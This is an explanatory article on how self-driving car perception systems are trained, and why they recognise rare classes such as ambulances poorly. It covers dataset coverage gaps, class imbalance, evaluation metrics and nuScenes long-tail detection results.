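# Training data and rare-case failures in machine perception of traffic, including confusion between emergency vehicles

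## How a vehicle's perception system learns to recognise things

Machine perception of traffic is the task of turning a vehicle's sensor readings into a description of its surroundings. Automatic braking and driverless taxis depend on it. The software that does this, the vehicle's perception system, produces a list of surrounding objects, each with a position, a speed and a class such as "car" or "pedestrian". Engineers train the system on examples instead of writing down what an ambulance, for instance, looks like. They collect recordings of traffic, people or other software label the objects in them, and a training program adjusts a model until its output agrees with the labels.

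The recordings contain many ordinary cars but few ambulances, overturned lorries or people in wheelchairs, so a model can become very good at recognising common things while staying poor at recognising rare ones. Emergency vehicles are a useful example because they are rare, they look different from one country to the next, their lights flash, and other drivers have to behave differently around them. It is hard to tell how many failures on the road come from thin training data, because several stages of software process an ambulance's image before the vehicle responds.

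### One ambulance, from sensor to steering

Suppose a self-driving car is waiting at a red light and an ambulance approaches the crossroads from the right. The camera records a grid of coloured pixels that includes the ambulance's stripes, lettering and lamps. The lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, returns a cloud of points that shows the shape and position of a large box on wheels but little about its paint. Radar measures its speed. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, describes the sensors' roles in much the same way and adds that radar still works in rain, fog and dust that block a camera's view. Data from one sensor can also correct errors in another's. In an example from Waymo (2021), the camera image appears to contain a stop sign, but lidar shows that it is a reflection in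 a shop window or a picture on the back of a bus.

The next component is the detector, a trained model that finds objects in an image or lidar scan. For each object, it outputs a box around it, a class from a fixed list, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Suppose it outputs a box with the class "ambulance" and a score of 0.62. Only testing can show whether the detector is right 62% of the time at that score. Engineers set a threshold, and the software drops every detection that scores below it, so a threshold of 0.5 would keep the ambulance and 0.7 would drop it. A very low threshold would also keep many false detections, and the car would brake for things that are not there.

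A tracker then links each object's detections over time, which gives its direction of travel and bridges moments when the detector missed it. *Detection of Active Emergency Vehicles using Per-Frame CNNs and Output Smoothing* (Fan, Bidstrup and colleagues, 2022) describes a working version from Aurora, a self-driving company. Its tracker only has to establish that an object is a vehicle. The software then crops a square around the vehicle from the camera image and, if the square is at least 18 pixels wide, passes it to a second model, which outputs the probability that this is an emergency vehicle with its lights flashing. One image is weak evidence, because every bulb was dark in 8.2% of the images of such vehicles. The system therefore stores the last 25 outputs for each vehicle and declares it an active emergency vehicle only if there are at least six outputs and more than half are positive.

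*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical order of the steps that follow perception. A prediction module forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds, a planner chooses a path and a manoeuvre, and a control layer converts these into steering, throttle and braking. The class assigned to an object affects what the car does. If the box on the right is a delivery van, it will presumably stop when its light turns red, and the car can go on green. If it is an ambulance, the car should wait. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, August 2017* (2017) shows a case in which the light had turned green, but the system had detected an ambulance coming from the right, and the car stayed where it was. The response also depends on the emergency vehicle's direction. A car may pull over for a siren behind it and yield at the intersection for one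 ahead, as Waymo (2017) explained when it fitted its minivans with microphones.

### Training on labelled examples

A detector is a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Supervised training sets the weights using labelled examples, which are sensor readings paired with the right answers. At Aurora, people watched a short video of each of about 12,000 vehicles and labelled the vehicle as a police car, ambulance, fire truck or none of these. For the emergency vehicles, they then marked, moment by moment, whether the beacon was flashing and whether a bulb was lit. Fan and colleagues trained their model on three quarters of the recordings and kept the rest for testing, since a model's score on examples it has already trained on is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones.

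Training needs a number for how wrong an output is, the loss. A common choice for classes is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the score that the model gave to the correct class. If the label is "ambulance" and the model gave "ambulance" 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it gave 0.1, the loss is 2.3. Detectors add a penalty for a misplaced box. Over $N$ examples, training tries to lower the average

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f_w(x_i),\, y_i),$$

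where $x_i$ is a sensor reading, $y_i$ its label, $f_w(x_i)$ the model's output with weights $w$, and $\ell$ the loss on that one example. The program works out in which direction a small change of each weight would reduce the loss, takes a small step that way, and repeats this many thousands of times, usually on a small batch of examples at each step.

Training reduces the model's average error across all examples. Unless engineers change the weighting, ten ambulances among ten thousand examples have a thousandth of the weight in that average, and a kind of vehicle that is absent from the data has none. The model may still recognise an ambulance in an unfamiliar livery, because what it learned from other ambulances, or from vans, often carries over, but the training procedure doesn't check whether this happens.

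The list of classes a detector can output is fixed before training starts. A detector with only "car", "truck" and "pedestrian" on its list cannot output "ambulance", however clear the picture.

### Counting the errors

Take an invented test with ten ambulances, ten fire engines and a hundred delivery vans, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5. A confusion matrix sets what each vehicle was against what the detector output:

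| True class | "Ambulance" | "Fire engine" | "Van" | No detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance (10) | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fire engine (10) | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Van (100) | 2 | 0 | 94 | 4 |

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found under the right name. For ambulances, read along the row: 6 of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, so read down the column: the detector output "ambulance" eight times and was right six times, which is 75%. (To count as right, a box also has to lie close enough to the labelled one. Tests differ in how close.)

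Precision and recall both change with the threshold. Raising it to 0.8 might leave only four "ambulance" detections, all correct, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 40%. Lowering it to 0.25 picks up the ambulance that had no detection, but also labels one more van as an ambulance. Seven of the ten detections are then correct, and precision and recall are both 70%.

Average precision (AP) summarises the trade-off between precision and recall in one number. To calculate it, an evaluator ranks every "ambulance" detection by confidence and, at each correct one, records the precision up to that point in the list. If these values in the example are 100, 100, 100, 100, 83, 75 and 70, and the three ambulances never labelled as ambulances count as zero, the sum divided by ten gives an AP of about 63. Most published tests report the mean of the AP over all classes, called mAP, and a respectable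 mAP can hide a bad score for one class. With only ten ambulances, detecting one more or one fewer also changes recall by ten percentage points.

Aurora's rule about the last 25 outputs involves the same trade-off. Fan and colleagues tested several minimum shares of positive outputs. Compared with a minimum of zero, requiring half raised precision by about 10% and lowered recall by about half a percent, while requiring 70% lowered recall by a fifth. The trained model and its training data were the same in both cases, so a threshold chosen after training can cause a system to miss many emergency vehicles.

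### Missed, misnamed, or recognised and mishandled

In the invented test, the system failed to detect one ambulance. An undetected object is missing from the planner's list, so the planner treats the space as empty unless another sensor has registered an obstacle there. Scarce training examples or a high threshold can cause this, as can a lorry that blocks the view, which more training data cannot fix.

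The system misclassified three more ambulances. With this kind of error, its estimates of position and speed may still be good enough for the car to avoid a collision, but its prediction and plan rest on a false assumption about how the ambulance will behave. How much this matters depends on which wrong class it assigns. A car that mistakes an ambulance for a fire engine still has reason to give way, but one that mistakes it for a van does not, and may pull out in front of it.

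A vehicle can still do the wrong thing in the six cases that the detector named correctly, and the matrix does not measure this. Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*, a Czech news report, describes a case from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus, asked a remote operator for advice, received wrong information, and drove past the bus. Since the taxi had stopped, its perception system had presumably recognised the bus, so training it on more pictures of school buses would probably not have helped.

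Some experimental evidence also supports treating these failures separately. *SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated traffic around an emergency vehicle and found that the scenes that were hard for detection were not the ones that were hard for prediction. Four lidar detectors did worst where traffic was clearing a path, which leaves vehicles packed together and off-centre in their lanes. Seven learned prediction models did worst where the emergency vehicle drove through a red light or a stop sign, and on average none of them did better than assuming that everything keeps its current velocity. The evidence comes from only seven simulated episodes, with the sensors mounted on the emergency vehicle itself. Every vehicle was labelled "car", so the results do not show how well any system recognises an ambulance.

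### Driver assistance and driverless taxis

The consequences of a recognition error depend partly on who is driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard on the subject, reserves Levels 3 to 5 for systems that perform the complete driving task. The lower levels cover driver assistance, from automatic emergency braking, which intervenes briefly, to Level 2 systems that steer and control speed together. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the driver's role at these levels as "You Drive, You Monitor". Product names can mislead. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer a car across a city, but the person in the driver's seat must still watch the road and be ready to take over.

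With driver assistance, the human driver is the safeguard when the system misses an ambulance, but not a very dependable one. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a summary of the board's crash investigations, reports that drivers can stop paying attention to driving for long periods, and that partial automation has "considerable limitations in detecting hazards".

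A driverless taxi (Level 4, confined to a limited service area) has no human driver to step in, so it must rely on other safeguards. Waymo says its vehicles have a separate validation layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. This check helps with a missed ambulance only if the layer gets information about the ambulance from a source other than the detector that missed it.

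### One model from sensors to path

Several companies have moved from a chain of separate modules to an end-to-end model, which takes in sensor readings, outputs a driving path or even steering commands, and is trained as a whole. Tesla switched to a single network in 2024, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Training is usually supervised, as described above, but the label is what the human driver did next instead of a class such as "ambulance". Nobody has to draw boxes around objects, and the model doesn't need a fixed list of classes, which might omit ambulances.

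These systems still need examples to learn from. Nebot and Berrio Perez are mostly enthusiastic about them, and write that those trained on millions of hours of driving respond sensibly to emergency vehicles without being programmed to. They also write that a model trained by imitation can struggle where examples are "sparse or absent", and that human drivers are themselves inconsistent in unusual situations. Developers therefore add a second training stage, which rewards safe driving in rare cases taken from the fleet or built in simulation. Real recordings are still the foundation, though they are costly to get for rare events, according to *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026).

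In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested how performance depends on the amount of training data by training a simple end-to-end model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. Of this driving, 91.8% was keeping to a lane, 5.2% turning and 3% changing lanes. With the full 8,192 hours, the predicted position three seconds ahead was off by an average of 0.88 metres in lane keeping, 1.54 metres in lane changes and 1.73 metres in turns. Scarcity may not be the only reason for the larger errors, since a turn is harder to predict than a straight line. More data helped, but with diminishing returns. They estimated that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, and 5% about 273,000. A larger network matched the smaller one's best result with only about 3,000 hours, so the amount of data is not the only limit. In a driving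 simulator, the gains stopped at 256 hours.

Waymo's current design falls between the two approaches. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that error signals flow back through the whole network during training, but one part of it still outputs individual objects, and engineers can check whether an ambulance is among them. Another part is based on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), this part can, for example, prompt the car to turn round or take another route when a vehicle is burning beside a lane that is physically clear. The knowledge behind that response also comes from training data, but from a much wider collection than recordings of traffic.

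## What driving datasets contain and what they leave out

A detector can learn to recognise ambulances from traffic recordings only if the training set includes some that are labelled as ambulances. Labelled examples may be missing because the recording cars never meet an ambulance, because engineers discard the frames that show one, or because the labellers' list has no category for it. Any of these can create a coverage gap, which is a kind of object, appearance or situation that occurs on the road but is absent or scarce in the training data. Companies keep most of their recordings private, so most of what outsiders can count is in public datasets, which researchers use to train and compare detectors.

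### Where and when the cars record

nuScenes, one of the most widely used of these datasets, contains city driving from two continents, which Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), in *nuScenes Revisited*, list among the things it was the first to offer. Argoverse 2, another large set, comes from Miami, Austin, Washington DC, Pittsburgh, Palo Alto and Detroit, according to *Argoverse 2 Sensor*, an online description of it. The stripes and colours of emergency vehicles differ between countries, as Akdag, Bondarev and De With (2022), in *Critical Vehicle Detection for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, point out. A model trained only on Argoverse 2 will therefore never have seen a Dutch or a Japanese ambulance, however many hours the cars drove.

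Fan and colleagues report that 81.1% of the recordings Aurora used for its emergency-vehicle detector are from the day and 18.9% are from the night. An ambulance at night is mostly lamps and glare, so daytime examples are probably only a partial substitute for nighttime ones.

### Which frames stay in the set

Cars record far more than anyone can label. For *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), people searched 423,798 driving images for rare objects. They spent more than a minute per image on average, or over 7,000 hours in total, and took eight months. Most projects label only a selection of images, and some favour busy or unusual places. The Indian Driving Dataset takes its frames densely from around "crowded and special interest places", according to the dataset catalogue Dataset Ninja.

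Other projects select images that contain rare objects. CODA, a collection of unusual road objects, draws its images from three existing datasets, including nuScenes. Selecting images this way gives researchers more rare objects per hour of labelling, but they can no longer tell from the dataset how rare the objects are. Embacher and colleagues, who kept every frame, found that their rare classes were often about ten times less frequent than CODA's. They also warn that selection can miss difficult examples. If the selection software overlooks a distant, half-hidden ambulance, it will be missing from both the training set and the test set, so testing will not reveal the problem.

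Labellers may not mark every object, even in the frames that engineers keep. Argoverse's *Overview* states that the training and validation recordings have labels for all objects within five metres of the area where a vehicle can drive. A child playing in a garden six metres from the road may therefore have no label.

### Which names the labellers may use

Scale AI, which labelled the nuScenes dataset, reports that it also chose the classes and wrote the labellers' instructions. The 23 classes include "ambulance" and "police" but not fire engines, which labellers presumably put under "truck". *data card nuScenes*, a summary of the dataset, lists 493,322 boxes around cars, 638 around police vehicles and 49 around ambulances. An ambulance gets a new box in each labelled frame where it appears, so the 49 boxes may show only a handful of ambulances.

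Most published results on nuScenes do not use the full list of classes. The standard benchmark, which researchers use to compare detectors, has ten. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) explains that the benchmark merges adults, children, construction workers and police officers into "pedestrian" and leaves out emergency vehicles, pushchairs and debris. Adults account for 208,240 boxes, so they dominate the "pedestrian" score, and a detector that does badly on children can still score well. Because emergency vehicles are left out, a detector's score does not fall even if it misses every ambulance.

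Ma and colleagues built a benchmark that puts the rare classes back. It has 18 classes, with a single class for emergency vehicles. They measured how uneven the data are with the imbalance factor,

$$\text{IF} = \frac{n_{\text{commonest}}}{n_{\text{rarest}}},$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled examples of a class. The result was 1,670 for nuScenes and 2,500 for the 26 classes of Argoverse 2. ImageNet-LT, an image collection that researchers use specifically to study imbalance, has a factor of 1,000.

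The factor depends on how finely the class list divides objects, so merging ambulances with police vehicles makes the dataset look more balanced even though the number of ambulances stays the same. With about 493,000 car boxes, a factor of 1,670 means that the rarest class has roughly 300 boxes. If ambulances were a separate class, with 49 boxes, the factor would be about 10,000. The two counts may cover slightly different parts of nuScenes, but that could hardly explain a sixfold difference.

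Argoverse 2 has more classes, but its labels contain less information about emergency vehicles. The official definitions, in Argoverse's *3D Object Detection*, put ambulances in the "truck" class with delivery vans and dustcarts. Fire engines are in "large vehicle" with motorhomes. The definitions don't mention police cars, which fit the definition of "regular vehicle". Nobody can use these labels to count the emergency vehicles in Argoverse 2 or to measure how often a detector recognises one.

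| Dataset | Ambulance | Police vehicle | Fire engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, full list | own class, 49 boxes | own class, 638 boxes | no class |
| nuScenes, standard benchmark | left out | left out | no class |
| nuScenes, long-tailed benchmark | "emergency vehicle" | "emergency vehicle" | no class of its own |
| Argoverse 2 | "truck" | "regular vehicle", by definition | "large vehicle" |
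| Aurora's recordings | own label | own label | own label |

A short list of classes can be reasonable. A detector can't learn much from 49 boxes, and a test on so few would be mostly noise. A car should also give way to an ambulance, a fire engine and a police car alike when their lights are flashing, so one class for all three loses little that the planner needs. *Mixed Signals* (2025), a newer driving dataset, uses a single class in this way. Argoverse 2, however, groups vehicles mainly by size and shape, which puts an ambulance in the same class as vehicles that have no right of way. It makes an exception for school buses, which have their own class, and the definition mentions that they can control traffic with a folding stop sign and flashing lights. The same reasoning would justify a class for ambulances.

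A dataset can also label a class but leave it out of testing. Argoverse 2 has 30 labels, according to *Argoverse 2* in the documentation of the py123d software library, but its detection test uses only the 26 with enough examples for training and testing. The test omits "animal", "official signaler", "railed vehicle" and "traffic light trailer". This makes sense statistically, but it means the test doesn't compare detectors on the rarest classes, such as people who direct traffic by hand.

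### Counting Aurora's ambulances

Aurora's recordings show how few examples can remain even when a company goes looking for them. Of about 12,000 vehicles, 3.4% are emergency vehicles, or about 408. This is probably a larger share than on an ordinary road, since Fan and colleagues set out to cover "rich scenes" with emergency vehicles. In nuScenes there is about one police or ambulance box for every 700 car boxes. Fan and colleagues then give the share of each type, and they put three quarters of the recordings into training:

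| Type | Share of emergency vehicles | Vehicles | In training | In testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 80.0% | 326 | 245 | 82 |
| Fire | 13.4% | 55 | 41 | 14 |
| Ambulance | 6.6% | 27 | 20 | 7 |

The last three columns are estimates that assume the percentages count vehicles, not images, and that the random split divided each type of vehicle in the same proportions. Of the 27 ambulances, the test set could easily contain five or nine instead of seven.

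Twenty ambulances is a small number for learning what ambulances look like. If they follow the pattern of the whole set, about four appear at night and two have their warning lights off. Each recording lasts up to 25 seconds and yields many images, but they all show the same livery, street and weather. Aurora's model has an easier task, because it only has to decide whether a vehicle is an active emergency vehicle, and it can learn a lot about flashing lights from the 245 police vehicles. But the test is a poor measure of how well the model recognises ambulances. Missing one of the seven ambulances in the test would lower recall on ambulances by 14 percentage points but overall recall by only about one point, and a model that missed all seven but recognised every police and fire vehicle would still have an overall recall of about 93%.

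Aurora's data doesn't seem to be unusual in having few ambulances. Excluding fire engines, police vehicles make up 92% of the emergency vehicles in Aurora's data and 93% of the emergency vehicle boxes in nuScenes. The similarity may be partly luck, since both datasets have few ambulances, but police cars patrol all day, while ambulances are mostly on the road when someone has called one.

### Pictures from the web

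Several earlier research projects took their images from YouTube channels devoted to emergency vehicles. Fan and colleagues object that such collections contain far too many emergency vehicles and too few of the many ordinary vehicles that a car meets. The emergency vehicles also tend to be close to the camera, whereas a self-driving car needs to recognise one as early as possible, when it is still far away and only a few pixels wide in the image.

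To recognise emergency vehicles and lorries with dangerous loads on roadside cameras, Akdag and colleagues gathered 10,424 images from Flickr, YouTube, traffic cameras and an existing collection of car photographs. The set has 1,087 fire engines, about twenty times as many as Aurora's, as well as 431 ambulances, 736 police cars and 480 military police cars. Together these make up 26% of the images. Of the 6,445 "standard cars", 5,000 come from the collection of car photographs and only 102 from traffic cameras. The six classes don't include ordinary vans, buses or recovery trucks, which are among the vehicles most easily confused with an ambulance or fire engine.

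Their best model classified 99.39% of test images correctly on average and got every ambulance and fire engine right. Some of that accuracy may come from differences between the image sources. All the fire engines come from Flickr and most of the ordinary cars come from a different collection, so a model can use the style of the photograph as well as the vehicle to classify an image. The test images come from the same mixture, so the test results can't show whether this happened.

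The high share of emergency vehicles also flatters the precision. Let $\pi$ be the share of vehicles that are emergency vehicles, $r$ the model's recall and $f$ the share of ordinary vehicles that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

A hypothetical model with $r = 0.99$ and $f = 0.01$ has a precision of 97% on a test where 26% of the vehicles are emergency vehicles. With Aurora's 3.4%, its precision falls to 78%. If one vehicle in 700 is an emergency vehicle, precision is 12%, and seven out of eight alarms are false. On a real road $f$ would probably rise too, since the ordinary vehicles there include harder cases. Fan and colleagues found that brake lights in a queue, the flashing lamps of construction vehicles and reflections of the sun caused false alarms in their first model.

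Web sources also change the mix of emergency vehicles. Google's *Emergency vehicle*, which covers part of a large collection of labelled sound clips, lists 3,659 annotations for police sirens and 1,939 for ambulance sirens. Google's *Fire engine, fire truck (siren)* lists another 3,199 for fire engines. Fire engines make up 36% of these annotations, compared with 13% of Aurora's emergency vehicles, and ambulances make up 22%, compared with 7%. Web images and clips can therefore help developers who have too few examples of ambulances, or who need liveries and sirens missing from their fleet's recordings, provided that the final test uses recordings from the road.

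### Datasets built around rare cases

SearchAD addresses the shortage differently, by adding labels to eleven existing datasets. Embacher and colleagues, at Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University, labelled 90 classes that are rare in driving, from wheelchairs and loose dogs to snowploughs. The training and validation sets contain 344,966 images with 513,265 bounding boxes. Fire, medical and police vehicles have separate classes, as do police motorcycles, firefighters, medical staff, police officers and active emergency lights.

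The total of half a million boxes is misleading because the boxes are spread very unevenly across the rare classes. Thirty of the 90 classes appear in fewer than 250 images each, which is less than one image in 1,300, and some appear in fewer than 50. *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, a blog post about the dataset by the software company Voxel51, reports roughly 125,000 boxes for traffic cones, 32 for firefighters, 14 for donkeys and 6 for medical personnel. On these figures, traffic cones make up about a quarter of all the boxes.

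The new labels help to distinguish classes that were recorded but never labelled from classes that were never recorded. KITTI, an older dataset, originally had labels for only eight classes, but Embacher and colleagues found 47 of their 90 classes in its images. Relabelling can't recover objects that the cars never recorded. The 80,314 nuScenes images in SearchAD contain 56 of the 90 classes, while WildDash2, with only 5,068 images, contains 80. Variety in the recorded scenes evidently matters more here than the number of images.

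Even careful labellers can't easily assign some vehicles to a single class. The SearchAD guideline for ambulances lists red or orange with white as identifying colours, along with lettering such as "Ambulancia", "Krankenwagen" or "Rettungsdienst". It gives a small fire engine as an example of a vehicle that could be mistaken for an ambulance. It also notes that some vehicles belong to both the fire department and the ambulance service, and that others are both police vehicles and ambulances. Some of the errors that a test counts as confusion between these classes may therefore be disagreements about the label.

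Software can produce labels much faster, but less consistently. OpenAD, a benchmark for unusual objects, has 206 classes produced by automatic labelling. Embacher and colleagues found "Traffic cone", "Cone", "Cones" and "Construction Cone" among them in a preview release. If these names stay separate, examples of one object are split across four classes, and a detector that labels a "Traffic cone" as "Cone" is marked wrong for a correct answer.

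Waymo's 2025 dataset for end-to-end driving targets rare situations rather than rare objects. According to Embacher and colleagues, Waymo filtered the scenarios beforehand, and the annotations describe whole scenarios. An end-to-end model can learn from such recordings how to respond to unusual scenes. But a detector could not learn to recognise an ambulance from the same recording alone unless the ambulance had a labelled box around it.

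## Why a rare class is learned badly

A person who has seen two or three ambulances can usually recognise the next one. nuScenes has 687 boxes around police vehicles and ambulances, so it is not obvious why detectors trained on it do badly on these vehicles. Some of the reasons follow from how training works, as simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows. Experiments are needed to measure how much each reason matters in practice, and most of the existing ones use nuScenes.

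### A small share of the loss

In an invented training set of 100,000 objects, 20 are ambulances. Partway through training, the model's loss on each ambulance is 3.0, which means it gives the correct class a score of about 0.05. Its loss on each other object is 0.05, a score of about 0.95. The ambulances contribute 20 × 3.0 = 60 to the total loss, and the other objects contribute 99,980 × 0.05 = 4,999. The ambulances therefore account for only about 1.2% of the total loss, even though the model gets them badly wrong.

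Suppose a change to the weights would lower the loss on each ambulance from 3.0 to 0.1, reducing the total loss by 58. Lowering the loss on every other object from 0.0500 to 0.0494 would reduce the total by about as much. If the change that helped with ambulances also added 0.0006 to the loss on every other object, the average loss would rise slightly, so training would not favor that change.

Training in small batches adds to the problem. If each step uses 1,000 objects drawn at random, about 82% of steps include no ambulance, and those steps adjust the weights only to fit cars, vans and other classes.

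A network can still learn to recognise ambulances. A large one may have enough capacity to fit both the ambulances and the cars, and as the loss on the cars approaches zero, the ambulances make up more of the remaining loss. Engineers can also change the weighting. Ma and colleagues trained their detectors with focal loss, which multiplies the loss on each object by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the score for the correct class, so objects the model already recognises count for very little. With the common choice $\gamma = 2$, the share of the 20 ambulances in the invented set rises from 1.2% to 82%.

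Focal loss appears to solve the problem completely here only because the invented set has no difficult cars. If 1,000 of the other objects were distant or half-hidden cars with a loss of 3.0 each, the ambulances' share would drop back to about 2%. Focal loss gives more weight to difficult examples whatever their class, and the difficult examples of common classes can easily outnumber all the examples of a rare one.

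### Odds learned from ordinary traffic

A detector's confidence also depends on how common each class was in its training data. Suppose it has to decide whether a large white vehicle is an ambulance ($A$) or a van ($V$), given the sensor evidence $x$. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(V\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid V)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(V)}.$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds that the vehicle is an ambulance given the evidence. The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely this evidence is from an ambulance than from a van. The last factor is the prior odds, the number of ambulances per van.

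In another invented example, suppose the training data has one ambulance per 1,000 vans, and the evidence is 100 times more likely if the vehicle is an ambulance than if it is a van. The posterior odds of an ambulance are then 100 × 1/1,000 = 0.1, a probability of only 9%. At the scene of an emergency, where there might be one ambulance for every five vans, the same evidence gives odds of 100 × 1/5 = 20, so the correct probability is 95%.

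A detector learns the prior odds of each class by minimizing its loss on the training data. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 vans and one ambulance, and the model cannot distinguish ten of the vans from the ambulance. It must then give all eleven vehicles the same score $p$ for "ambulance", and their combined loss is $-\ln p - 10\ln(1-p)$. This is lowest at $p = 1/11$, or 9%. That score is correct for ordinary traffic, where ten out of eleven such vehicles are vans. It is far too low at an emergency scene, where ambulances are most likely to be, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 will drop the ambulance there.

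The scene may also contain clues, such as stopped traffic or a crowd, which are part of $x$ too. A detector that processes the whole image can use them, but only if it has been trained on enough emergency scenes, which are also rare.

A prior that is too low does more harm on the road than in most published tests. Average precision (AP) depends only on how the confidence scores rank the detections of one class. If the odds for every possible ambulance are too low by the same factor, the ranking and the AP stay the same. Such a prior therefore can't explain a very low AP for a rare class. Either the detector ranks other things above the real ambulances, or it does not output "ambulance" for them at all.

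### Essential and accidental features

Even with the right weighting and prior odds, a few examples may not show which of their features matter. Suppose a training set has five ambulances and 100 accidental features, such as a wet road, a tree behind the vehicle or sunlight from the left. Each feature is present for half of all vehicles, whatever their type. The chance that all five ambulances have a particular feature or all lack it is $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 1/16$, so this will happen by luck for about six of the 100 features.

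Each of the six coincidences doubles the model's odds that a vehicle is an ambulance, because every ambulance in the training data has it and only half of the vans do. Together they multiply the odds by $2^6 = 64$, nearly as much as the genuine evidence in the earlier example, but they don't help the model recognise the next ambulance. With 20 ambulances in the training data, the expected number of such coincidences falls to 0.0002.

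Real features overlap and are less evenly split, so the numbers shouldn't be taken literally. But the calculation shows why extra boxes around the same five ambulances help so little, since most of the coincidences would remain.

A class can also cover very different objects. *SemLT3D* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "debris", which may be a ladder, a rubbish container or fallen cargo. A few hundred examples of debris may include only one or two ladders.

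Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) models a dataset as a mixture of many subgroups, a few common and most of them rare. For ambulances, a subgroup might be one city's livery seen from behind at night. Many subgroups appear exactly once in the training set. No learning method can tell whether a single example comes from a real subgroup that will turn up again or is an oddity, perhaps mislabelled. Feldman proves that, if the subgroup frequencies have a long tail, a method has to memorise the labels of these single examples to come close to the best possible accuracy, even though some of the labels will be useless or wrong.

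Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 training examples are each the only example of their subgroup, and that a typical one of these subgroups makes up about one in 100,000 vehicles on the road. A model that gets all of these subgroups wrong loses only about two percentage points of overall accuracy, even though it fails on every vehicle in them. The theory also helps to explain why compressing a model, as engineers may do to fit it into a vehicle's computer, can reduce accuracy more on rare subgroups than on common ones, since a smaller model has less room to memorise.

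Memorising one ambulance helps a model recognise others that look very much like it, but does little to help it recognise one with a different shape and livery.

### How accuracy grows with the number of examples

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured the relation between frequency and performance in models that learn from captioned images on the web. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 test sets. For each concept they counted the training images that both showed it and named it in the caption, and they compared these counts with the performance of 34 models. Ten of the models match images with text, and the other 24 generate images. Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count $n$:

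$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\log_{10} n.$$

Each tenfold increase in examples gives about the same gain. If $b$ were ten percentage points (another invented figure), going from 100 to 1,000 examples would take 900 new images and add ten points, and the next ten points would take 9,000 more.

Accuracy could be higher for common concepts because their training images are more likely to include some that closely resemble the test images. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million and trained again. Accuracy fell substantially, but the straight line relating accuracy to concept frequency remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic images with a different mix of concepts.

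They then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts. The 40 models tested scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, though the gap was narrower for larger models. Wen and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* that models trained on captions are noticeably less affected by imbalance in their training data than models trained on a fixed list of classes. Most traffic detectors are trained on a fixed list.

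The straight line is an average over many concepts of similar frequency, and a single concept can lie well above or below it. The models also worked on whole images, while a detector has to detect and locate an object that may be 20 pixels wide. The relationship therefore needs to be tested separately on driving data.

### Rare classes in nuScenes

Peri, Dave and colleagues set up such a test in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2023), and Ma and colleagues extended it. The nuScenes recordings contain 1,000 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, with two labelled frames per second. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes the usual test procedure, which uses 150 of these scenes, with 6,019 labelled frames. The procedure measures the distance on the ground between the centres of the detection and the labelled object, and averages the AP over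 four distance limits, from half a metre to four metres.

Ma and colleagues retrained existing detectors, most of them designed for the ten standard classes, on all 18. They called a class common if it had more than 50,000 labelled objects, medium if it had 5,000 to 50,000, and rare if it had fewer than 5,000. The six rare classes are children, police officers, pushchairs, emergency vehicles, debris, and "personal mobility", which includes scooters and wheelchairs.

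One of the best detectors on common classes was CMT, a single network that uses both cameras and lidar. Its mAP was 79.9 on the common group, 53.0 on the medium group and 4.8 on the rare group. The AP for individual classes shows the same drop in other detectors:

| Class | BEVFormer (cameras) | DeepInteraction (cameras and lidar) | CMT (cameras and lidar) | Late fusion (separate camera and lidar detectors) |
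|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 60.8 | 84.9 | 88.6 | 86.3 |
| Adult | 50.3 | 85.9 | 87.7 | 86.2 |
| Child | 3.9 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 8.8 |
| Emergency vehicle | 0.2 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Pushchair | 1.1 | 30.9 | 0.9 | 37.7 |
| Police officer | 0.9 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 25.6 |

The detectors found many rare objects but labeled them as a more common class, so CMT's AP of 6.9 for emergency vehicles does not mean that it failed to notice 93% of them. CenterPoint, a lidar-only detector, had an AP of only 0.1 for children, but its recall for pedestrians was 95.5% when Ma and colleagues ignored the type of pedestrian.

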